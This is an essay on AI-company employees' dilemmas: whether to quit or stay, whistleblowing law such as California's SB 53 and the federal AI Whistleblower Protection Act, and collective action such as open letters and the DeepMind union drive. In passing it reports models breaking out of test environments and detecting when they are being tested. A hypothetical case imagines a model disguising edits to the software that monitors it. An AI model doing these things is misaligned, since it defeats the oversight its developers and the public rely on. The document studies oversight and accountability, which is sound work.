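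Even if only consequences matter, the argument can mislead a group. Suppose 100 researchers are building a system that they all think has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. The company can replace up to 29 of them, but each replacement is slightly less careful and adds 0.01 percentage points to the risk. If 30 or more leave, the company has to postpone the project and do more safety work, which cuts the risk to 5%.

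| Researchers who leave | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 10.01% |
| 29 | 10.29% |
| 30 or more | 5% |

Anyone who expects the other 99 to stay is right to think that being the only one to leave would make things slightly worse. All 100 can therefore reason correctly, stay, and together produce a 10% risk, even though each of them would prefer 5%.

The answer changes for a researcher who might be the thirtieth to leave. If she is, her departure would cut the risk by 5.29 points, more than 500 times the harm of leaving in vain. In this example, leaving lowers the expected risk if she thinks there is even a 1-in-500 chance that she is the thirtieth. She can hardly estimate that chance without knowing what her colleagues intend to do, which is one reason employees write joint letters.

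The argument also holds only if the replacement would be equally able but less careful. A less able replacement would slow the work down, and an equally careful one would do no extra harm.

### "I have more influence inside" and "my work is only a small part"

The claim to have influence is easier to test, because an employee can list the decisions she changed in the past year. If she delayed a release or got a dangerous model locked down, her leaving would be a real loss. If she remembers only meetings where people listened politely, she may resemble the American officials in Hirschman's book who privately opposed the Vietnam War. Their superiors came to treat them as official dissenters, whose predictable objections were easy to discount. An employee also can't easily claim both that the company depends on her judgement and that it could replace her tomorrow with no loss of skill.

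The other common argument is that one person's share of the work is too small to matter. Milgram tested something close to this. In one variation the volunteer only read out the test questions while an actor pressed the switches, and 37 of 40 volunteers carried on to the end. The division of labour made it easier to take part, although the supposed shocks to the victim were the same.

A small share of a large harm can still be serious. Suppose a project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people, and a thousand employees contribute equally. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, or one per employee. Few people would accept one expected death as a side effect of their job if they alone caused it.

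### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and posted his reasons on X. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people.)

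According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, the researcher thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly.

This is the replaceability argument applied to a company. It has the same weakness, because several developers can each believe they are the careful one and each have a reason to hurry. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, observe that people who feared reckless corporate AI development founded first OpenAI and then Anthropic, and that the same market incentives then captured both. Anthropic's founders had quit OpenAI, so their departure added another competitor to the race.

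Coxon disclosed little that was new, and Gizmodo notes that he acknowledged he wasn't revealing secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He was judging where the company was heading and did not allege a specific breach that a regulator or evaluator could check.

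His post stood out partly because two people who still worked at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, said he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes his view that Anthropic "is trying its best" but has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on how to oversee AI models, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were generally more concerned. He said developers kept going because of commercial incentives and the belief that they were racing less responsible rivals.

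Both men had stayed at the company, so nobody could attribute their agreement to a grudge against a former employer. They confirmed that the fear was real inside the company, but this is weaker than confirming that the danger is real. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Hubinger gave a personal estimate and that plenty of serious researchers put the figure far lower. His estimate is not an outlier, though. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome from losing control of advanced AI.

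Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (Huamani, 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more" than he disagreed. The blogger paddo writes in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that Amodei then published a plan to keep building.

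Amodei committed Anthropic that month to hosting embedded evaluators and later delayed a training run. Coxon may have added to the pressure for both, but he was far from its only source. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had called in July for tools to slow automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic had also paused some evaluations over the summer, after their models broke out of test environments. It is even harder to identify anything Anthropic changed because Hubinger and Marks spoke up.

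### David Robinson's departure from OpenAI

David Robinson had worked closer to launch decisions than Coxon. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, led transparency work on its safety team and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. The Chinese article *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (凤凰网, 2026) says he also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

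On 3 October 2026 he explained in *The Atlantic* why he had quit. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) summarizes his argument that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but that the inevitable failures become more dangerous as the models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep a single human mistake from causing a disaster. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, and blamed the culture. This roughly fits the problem of many hands, in which decent people each do their part and together produce a result that is too risky.

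People who knew him treated the resignation itself as evidence. The researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) called him one of the most principled and pragmatic people he knew, and urged others to take notice when such a person decides that a problem is "too endemic to solve from the inside".

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, also reports that the company shelved a launch of its Astra model that week after the model failed OpenAI's own safety tests. The essay can't be credited with this correction. If Robinson contributed, it was more likely through the safety rules he had helped to write earlier, which would support the argument for working inside AI companies.

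A narrower objection can give a company something definite to change, because amending a contract is much easier than answering the charge that the whole industry is reckless. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026 after the company agreed to put its models on a classified military network. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI defended the agreement but moved to clarify the limits on military use after criticism from employees and outsiders. Kalinowski's resignation was only part of that criticism.

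### Where conscience fails

Money gives employees a reason to keep quiet. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, though he kept his equity in OpenAI. With Anthropic preparing a stock market listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion, leaving early can mean giving up a lot of money. Those who leave later attract suspicion. 凤凰网 quotes internet users who joked that people find their moral compass once their grandchildren no longer need to work, and who wanted every such letter to state how much stock its author had held and sold. The suspicion may be unfair to some of them, because wealth also makes it possible to speak freely, but disclosing the stock would help readers judge.

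Money and status influence people, but people also get used to things. Milgram asked his volunteers to raise the shock by 15 volts at a time, so they never had to choose directly between 0 and 450 volts. Coxon told Axios that models detecting when they are being tested had once been science fiction and was now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A researcher who would have been appalled by such behaviour three years ago may now write it up in a routine report.

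If Marks is right that concern rises with seniority, a lack of information can't fully explain why the work continues. His claim is an insider's impression, and nobody appears to have surveyed the staff. But it fits the race argument that the more dangerous someone thinks the technology is, the more they may want their own company to build it before a careless rival does.

Departures also change the makeup of the remaining staff. Nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) had left by August 2024, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). The Next Web lists several OpenAI safety teams that lost their leaders or closed. OpenAI had promised one of them, the Superalignment team, a fifth of the company's computing power, but dissolved it in May 2024 after both its leaders left. OpenAI's heads of safety and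 ethics and its "chief futurist" all announced their departures in August 2026, though Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributed the company's recent personnel changes mainly to strategy.

Suppose five people on a safety committee put the chance of a serious accident at 30%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5%, an average of 14%. If the two most worried resign, the average drops to about 7%, although the model has not changed. An executive who consults the committee will hear that its members have become more confident.

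### The case for staying

Executives at both companies deny that safety and capability are inherently in conflict. According to Nolan, they argue that more powerful models also seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time, although the consequences can be worse when they don't. Anthropic has said it will "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". These replies would be more convincing if outsiders could see how often the companies had put safety first.

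Employees who agree with the warnings but stay also face criticism. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found the public replies from Anthropic's staff more shocking than Coxon's resignation. But these employees have a good reason to stay, because if they leave, the models will still exist and fewer worried people will be reading the logs. Outsiders see almost nothing of a model that a company uses only internally, so losing these employees could break the accountability chain at the detection stage.

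This defence is much stronger for some jobs than for others. Hubinger works on making models safe, whereas Coxon's research helped make them more capable. A capabilities researcher who stays to have influence has to weigh that influence against how much her own work speeds up AI development.

Anyone who stays can guard against getting used to the danger by writing down in advance what would make them leave. A researcher might decide to resign if her company uses a model that has failed the company's own tests for sabotage. If she tells a few colleagues, she will find it harder to relax that condition later, and managers who hear of it will have some reason not to use such a model.

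## Whistleblowing: channels, legal protection and evidence

Whether the law protects an employee who raises a concern depends on whom she tells. This matters a great deal in the United States, where most private employers can fire someone for any reason that no law forbids.

### From a manager to the press

Employees raise most concerns first with a manager, who may be able to fix the problem quickly, but if the manager disagrees, the concern may go no further. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who tell a superior about something they reasonably believe is illegal. But reporting problems is a safety tester's job, and Ganz and Koch (2026) warn in *AI Whistleblowing Law* that an employer may argue that such a report was ordinary work and therefore doesn't count as whistleblowing.

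Her next option is a formal internal channel, such as a hotline, which takes the concern to company investigators. OpenAI has had an anonymous hotline since April 2024 and published its whistleblowing policy that October. But its channels run through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against her, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a non-profit that supports insiders and campaigns for stronger laws. Its case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* reports that by January 2026 no other major AI company had published its full policy, though Anthropic had shared details of its own and promised to publish it. It also cites scores from the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, for whether companies say clearly that confidentiality agreements can't block safety reports. Anthropic got 10 out of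 10, OpenAI and Google got 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers got 0.

SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and to give monthly updates to anyone who files a report. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, notes that a company could often work out who filed a report, especially if few people are allowed to use the channel, and that the act does not explicitly forbid companies from trying.

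The same law requires the developer to share reports like hers, and its responses, with officers and directors at least once a quarter, so directors hear about concerns that managers might prefer to keep to themselves. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that this does not apply to an officer or director whom the report accuses. A report that arrives just after one quarterly update can wait three months for the next, which is too long if the company plans to hand its research over to a model in three weeks.

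She can also go to a regulator. SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general or a federal authority about catastrophic risks, but the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in if the company has broken no law. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports from companies, has no clear power to make them change anything. LawAI adds that the law doesn't guarantee anonymity or confidentiality to people who use these outside channels.

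If a whistleblower goes to the press, everyone learns of the concern, including the company's competitors. SB 53 does not explicitly protect her even if the danger is imminent, and Ganz and Koch say protecting disclosures to the public would be unprecedented in American law. She may also have signed a contract that restricts her. Meta used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her book about the company. Transformer's reporter, who has worked with many whistleblowers, found that almost all had already tried an official channel and failed.

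### The Right to Warn letter and the SEC complaint

Many of these channels and protections date from a dispute at OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on its governance team, refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company. By refusing, he risked losing about $1.7 million to $2 million in shares, roughly 85% of his family's net worth. After the press reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares and dropped the clause barring criticism.

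On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to:

- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism;
- create anonymous ways to report risks;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- refrain from retaliating against employees who share confidential information about risks.

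OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to its hotline and its new safety committee.

In July, OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements broke an SEC rule against impeding people from reporting securities violations to the agency. OpenAI denied ever trying to bar disclosures to regulators. AIWI found no public record of any SEC action in response, but five senators wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to ask about the agreements. Anthropic stopped using similar terms in its severance agreements and said it would not enforce the old ones.

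These gains were real but rested mostly on company promises. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* observes that the law that had let OpenAI propose such contracts had not changed. Another developer could write a similar agreement, which might frighten an employee into silence even if a court would refuse to enforce it.

### Dangers that break no law

The signatories' deeper problem was that most of what they feared was legal. Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report violations of the law. This works well enough in an old industry, where legislators have had decades of accidents to base rules on. It also gives judges a fairly clear test, because they can compare the report with a statute without deciding how dangerous a machine is.

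Few such rules exist for AI. LawAI imagines a company whose own tests show that users could easily trick a model into giving effective help with biological weapons. If the company releases the model anyway and no law forbids the release, California's general whistleblower statute does not protect a tester who warns the government.

No federal statute protects all private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has instead passed separate laws for particular industries, and some, such as the railway law, cover reports of hazardous conditions as well as violations. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers "substantial and specific" dangers, but only when government employees report them. Illinois and New York apply a similar standard to every employee in the state.

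Trade-secret law has the same gap. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do it to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Someone who hands over test logs to show that a lawful project is dangerous may not be immune.

### What SB 53 protects

California tried to close part of this gap with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The act covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI reported that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, and only OpenAI to have passed both thresholds.

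Any employee of these companies can report a violation of the act itself. For example, she might tell the attorney general that her employer hid a serious incident, made misleading public claims about catastrophic risk, or ignored its published safety framework. Before SB 53, such conduct often violated no legal duty.

The protection for reporting a lawful danger is much narrower. It applies only to "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. It must do so in one of three ways:

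- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight;
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

An expected 49 deaths would fall below the threshold in California's AI law, and a cyberattack that a person told the model to carry out would not count, however large. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes some of the law's narrowness to late amendments that made fewer people eligible for protection. The law excludes the staff of independent evaluators and also contractors, although AI companies often hire contractors to test models.

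An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and ask a judge to stop it, and the company must pay her legal fees if she wins. She only has to show that her report contributed to the retaliation. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. This shift in the burden of proof may be the most valuable part of the law, because employers rarely write down that they are firing someone for speaking up.

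*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

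The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A company with half a billion dollars in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes, so any real deterrent has to come from the employee's lawsuit and the publicity around it.

### The European rules and the federal bill

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, including product safety and data protection. It covers employees, former staff, contractors and job applicants, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and usually give substantive feedback within three months. The directive also protects people who go public if the official channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

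In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened a secure online tool for reports about AI companies. People who used it to report breaches of the EU's AI Act did not yet have the full protection of the EU Whistleblower Directive, which the act's timetable applied only from 2 August 2026. Until then, the directive fully protected them only if their concern also fell under another EU law, such as the rules on product safety.

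Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792, House companion H.R.3460) in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a supervisor, a regulator, the attorney general or a member of Congress. If the company retaliated, they could get their job back, double back pay and damages. The company could not force them into private arbitration or enforce a confidentiality agreement against a protected report.

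Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* but find gaps in it. Their strongest objection is to a clause that protects a report of danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond". An employer could point to almost any response, and the whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger was real and that the response was inadequate. The bill also has no provision for engineers whose visas depend on their employer, and it does not say whether back pay includes shares they have not yet received. At Anthropic the median engineer reports total pay of about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity.

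By 20 August 2026 the bill had not passed. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought the defence bill gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also included some protections.

### One researcher's case under each law

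Suppose a researcher in San Francisco works on making training more efficient. She learns that her company, a large frontier developer, lets an unreleased model start training runs and edit the software that monitors it, and that nobody reviews the edits. She thinks the model could escape the company's control. No law forbids the arrangement, and her job does not involve safety.

| Law | Does it cover her? | Does it cover this danger? |
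|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Yes | No, because the company has broken no law |
| SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic risk | Doubtful, because of her job | Perhaps, if she reasonably expects harm on the scale the act requires |
| New York or Illinois law, if she worked there | Yes | Probably, if the danger is substantial and specific |
| EU directive, if she worked there | Yes | Only if the arrangement breaches EU law or defeats its purpose |
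| S.1792, if Congress passed it | Yes | Probably, unless the company had "appropriately" responded |

Her position under SB 53 depends on how a court reads "covered employee". A broad reading could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, while a narrow one might include only the team that handles catastrophic risks. She would have to risk her career before learning which reading the court adopted. A colleague on the safety team could report the same facts with much less doubt about being covered.

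Her best option may be to look for a commitment the company has broken. If its published framework says that a person will review every change to the monitoring software, skipping those reviews violates SB 53, and any employee may report the violation. A careful company could avoid this by committing to less in its framework.

The logs could also change her position. If they show that the model disguised an edit to get past its monitors, outside any test designed to provoke this, that may be a critical safety incident, which SB 53 requires the company to report to the state within 15 days. The researcher can report a failure to do so, but only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company didn't report the incident, which may be hard to know for someone outside the safety team.

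In Europe, her difficulty would instead be that the AI Act mostly governs models that companies put on the European market, so a model that never leaves a company's own servers may break none of its rules. The federal bill would suit her best, since it applies regardless of job title and sets no minimum number of deaths. But if the company replied to her memo by assigning an engineer to skim the edits once a week, its lawyers could call that an appropriate response.

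Someone in her position should talk to a lawyer before copying any files. AIWI also runs a service that lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. The answers might help her judge whether her fear is reasonable.

### Devin Kim's suit against xAI

On 9 June 2026, the AI engineer Devin Kim sued his former employer xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and its parent company, SpaceX, for retaliation in a California state court. He had joined xAI in 2024 and risen to a leadership position within months. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim alleges that Elon Musk expected proper safety testing but that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected it. He says Ba abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to give company leaders a presentation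 on safety.

Neither company immediately responded to reporters' questions about the suit. On 16 October Kim repeated his account to the New York City Council. He testified that he had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons, and that his boss had called safety work useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. According to *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026), a SpaceX government relations manager told the same hearing that she did not know about the incident. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, said afterwards she believed the manager was lying. That is also only an allegation, and a manager elsewhere in the group might not know why a subsidiary had fired someone a year earlier.

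Kim has to rely on older California rules about illegal conduct because the firing he describes came before SB 53 took effect. He therefore alleges that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from fomenting discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. A judge may or may not accept that a warning about future crimes is a report of a violation. Kim now leads the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, so he has a public cause as well as a private claim, but that doesn't make his account less likely to be true.

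### What 30 whistleblowers went through

AI has produced too few whistleblowers to study statistically, so *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) uses cases from other industries. The 30 cases were drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. They ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries, with intelligence and energy the most common. Beri spent about 90 to 180 minutes on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews and news reports. Where the record was unclear, he gave a range. The retaliation rate of 57–67%, for example, means that 17 of the 30 whistleblowers certainly suffered retaliation and another three may have.

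The typical whistleblower was a well-educated, middle-aged employee of a large organisation who was doing well there. At least 87% seemed to have moral reasons for speaking up. At least a third also had a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. The main deterrents were fear of retaliation, social pressure, and doubt that anyone would act on the report.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation and half outside, but at least 83% eventually reported it outside. Only four sought anonymity, and two of them later had their identities exposed. Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57% but helped those of 17–30%.

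Beri and Baker use these findings to design an official whistleblower office for AI. Their ten recommendations include:

- rewards based on a share of the penalty, and penalties high enough to make breaking the law unprofitable;
- a ban on retaliation, and witness protection for people who receive threats;
- anonymous reporting, with strong computer security at the office itself;
- enough staff to sort the tips;
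- publicity, and advice for people who aren't sure whether they have seen a violation.

The rewards would follow the SEC's scheme, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties their information brings in. Beri and Baker suggest a higher share for AI because careers in the field pay so well. If California paid 30% of SB 53's maximum $1 million penalty, the whistleblower would get only $300,000, a little over half the median Anthropic engineer's annual pay. Rewards would do nothing for the researcher in San Francisco if the danger were lawful, because there would be no penalty to share.

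The sample is a weak basis for some of these conclusions, as the study largely acknowledges. It contains only famous cases in which somebody eventually listened. People who reported anonymously are less likely to become famous, so the true share who seek anonymity is probably well above 13%. The study also cannot show that moral conviction makes people report, because colleagues who kept quiet may have felt just as strongly. The sample is also small. Even if it were perfectly representative, 17 cases of retaliation out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 73%.

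The most important finding for AI may be how long whistleblowers took to report. At least two thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, and where the wrongdoing was continuing and had a known end, it typically lasted about three years. Reporting within a year is quick enough to stop a long-running fraud, but an AI company can train a model, use it internally and start on its successor in less time than many of these whistleblowers took to report.

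### Secrets, security and false alarms

AI companies have legitimate secrets. LawAI argues that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could obtain a rival's model weights or best ideas by hiring one of the rival's employees and calling the theft whistleblowing. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or hostile governments reproduce it.

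Both objections are strong against unlimited protection for public disclosure, but much weaker against protection for confidential reports to officials trained to handle them, which SB 53 and the federal bill mainly provide. LawAI suggests that a single secure government channel could ease companies' fears, particularly if it were the only protected one. But if that channel ignored a warning, the employee would have no other protected way to raise it. A better arrangement would protect confidential reports to several bodies, and protect a public warning only if those bodies failed to act or the danger was imminent. The public warning could describe the danger without giving the technical details.

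False alarms are a more practical worry. In the 2024 financial year the SEC received about 24,980 tips and paid awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker cite estimates that only 30 to 50 staff sort these tips, or about 500 to 800 tips each. An AI office would receive far fewer, but it would need staff who can read a training log, and it would have to compete for them with AI companies, which pay very well.

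Beri and Baker reply that a false tip does little damage if the office rejects it. The harm comes when companies expect punishment whether or not they obey the law. SB 53 and the federal bill also filter out some weak reports, since they protect only whistleblowers with reasonable beliefs. Reasonable people can still be wrong about a new technology, so some false alarms will get through.

Executives also fear that their companies will become unmanageable if any disagreement can turn into a legal case. Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, argues that good internal channels help companies because leaders hear about problems while they are still small. He has an interest in saying so, but some evidence from other industries supports him. Ganz and Koch cite research in which whistleblowers uncovered 40% of fraud and internal audits uncovered 16.5%.

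Another objection is that whistleblowing has not slowed AI development. The 2024 disclosures led to new contracts, company policies and laws, but nobody has shown that they delayed any model. One accurate reply is that the Right to Warn signatories asked for freedom to speak, not a pause, but this concedes most of the objection.

The public record may make whistleblowing look less effective than it is. If a company quietly postpones a launch because of an engineer's internal report, the engineer has no reason to call a reporter, so the cases that reach the press are disproportionately those in which the internal channel failed. But there may be very few quiet successes. Koch wants companies to publish how often employees use their internal channels and what happened to each report, which would help outsiders find out how common such successes are. OpenAI had not committed to publishing this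 information when Transformer reported on the idea in December 2025.

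## Employees acting together and the bargaining power they have

Whistleblower law mostly helps an individual employee after her employer has punished her. When several hundred employees raise the same objection together, the employer may decide not to punish any of them, because it depends on their work.

### What changes when employees act together

Employees who protest are safer in large numbers. A large company can dismiss all ten engineers who sign a protest letter, but if 500 sign and it is still willing to dismiss only ten, each signer has a 2% risk of dismissal. Even so, Google fired 50 employees in 2024 who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government, as Lovely notes in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. American labour law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a union, but it excludes supervisors and gives much less certain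 protection to people who object to their employer's choice of customer.

Employees who sign a public letter also learn who shares their concerns. Twenty researchers may each worry about a launch and each mistake the others' silence for confidence. An anonymous survey would show them how many share the worry, but with a public list of names, each also knows that the others have seen it. Philosophers and economists call this common knowledge. It matters to anyone who would act only if enough others did, such as a researcher whose resignation would achieve something only if 29 colleagues left too.

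Employees acting together can also threaten to stop a project by leaving. Colleagues can usually cover for one missing researcher, but not for most of a team. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and rivals would gladly hire those who do. The group's bargaining power depends on whether managers believe it would leave.

### Two protests against Pentagon contracts

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and several resigned. The protest led Google not to renew the contract, but the Pentagon continued the work with other companies.

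Employees tried again in February 2026, when the Pentagon was demanding unrestricted use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or weapons that kill without human oversight. Staff at Google and OpenAI then published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own leaders to hold to the same two limits. They wrote that the government was playing the companies off against each other, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*). The letter was meant to make those positions known across the rival companies.

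The open letter supporting Anthropic had over 200 signatures by 27 February and nearly 900 by 10 March. In an early count, almost 400 of the 450 signatories worked at Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. The imbalance mattered because OpenAI, with far fewer signatories, was the first to give way. It made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). In April, Google let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", although more than 600 of its employees had signed another letter against such work.

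The signers knew one another's views, but this did not bind their executives, who could still sign the contract. The letter did not explicitly threaten resignations. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that, according to current and former Google employees, layoffs and cost-cutting had eroded the leverage they had in 2018.

More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label. They couldn't make their employers refuse the work, but they could give a judge an expert view from people whose companies might have profited from Anthropic's exclusion.

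### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Some DeepMind staff in London concluded that they needed a more lasting way to apply pressure than writing letters. In early May 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced that 98% of its members there had voted to seek recognition of the CWU and a second union, Unite, as the staff's official representatives. This would be the first union at a frontier developer. But only CWU members voted, and the union did not say how many there were, so the 98% is weak evidence of support among the roughly 1,000 people it hopes to represent.

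They want Google to:

- stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI;
- restore its pledge, dropped in February 2025, not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms;
- create an independent ethics body;
- let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds.

On 19 May Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. The talks failed, and on 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which settles recognition disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. A CWU official complained that managers had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides of the question, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

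Even a clear win in the ballot might not get the unions what they want. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that management says staff could bargain over hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts the company takes. British law largely supports this position, since compulsory recognition covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree to more. The unions have a better chance of winning a right to refuse projects than of getting a contract cancelled, because that right at least concerns what an employee must do at work.

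The organisers have also considered "research strikes", in which staff would avoid work likely to improve Gemini significantly but continue with minor updates so that managers don't notice. This might slow the product, but British law protects strikers only after a formal ballot and notice to the employer, which would reveal the strike. A company that doesn't know about a strike also has no reason to make concessions to end it.

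The campaign may already have produced one result. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer and union supporter who resigned in October, published her DeepMind contract, which barred her from criticising the company for life. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend such clauses for existing staff, a change that would also help journalists and regulators. Employees at Meta have won a small concession on their own working conditions. More than 1,600 signed a petition against a programme that recorded their computer use to train AI models, and Meta agreed to let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time (Bansal, 2026, *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*).

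### The staff letter that defeated OpenAI's board

The most powerful employee action at an AI company so far worked against oversight. In November 2023 a non-profit's board controlled OpenAI's business. The directors' duty was to the non-profit's mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. On 17 November they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving no examples.

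After OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to him and to any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though, as a director, he had voted for the dismissal days before. Within five days of the dismissal, OpenAI had announced Altman's return, and three of the four directors who removed him were leaving the board.

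Over 90% of the staff had signed the letter, and Microsoft had promised to hire them all. No later letter from AI employees has carried a comparable threat. The signers may not have meant it. That December, Business Insider reported that many of them did not want to work for Microsoft. But the directors could hardly risk finding out, since a company without staff would have been of no use to the mission either.

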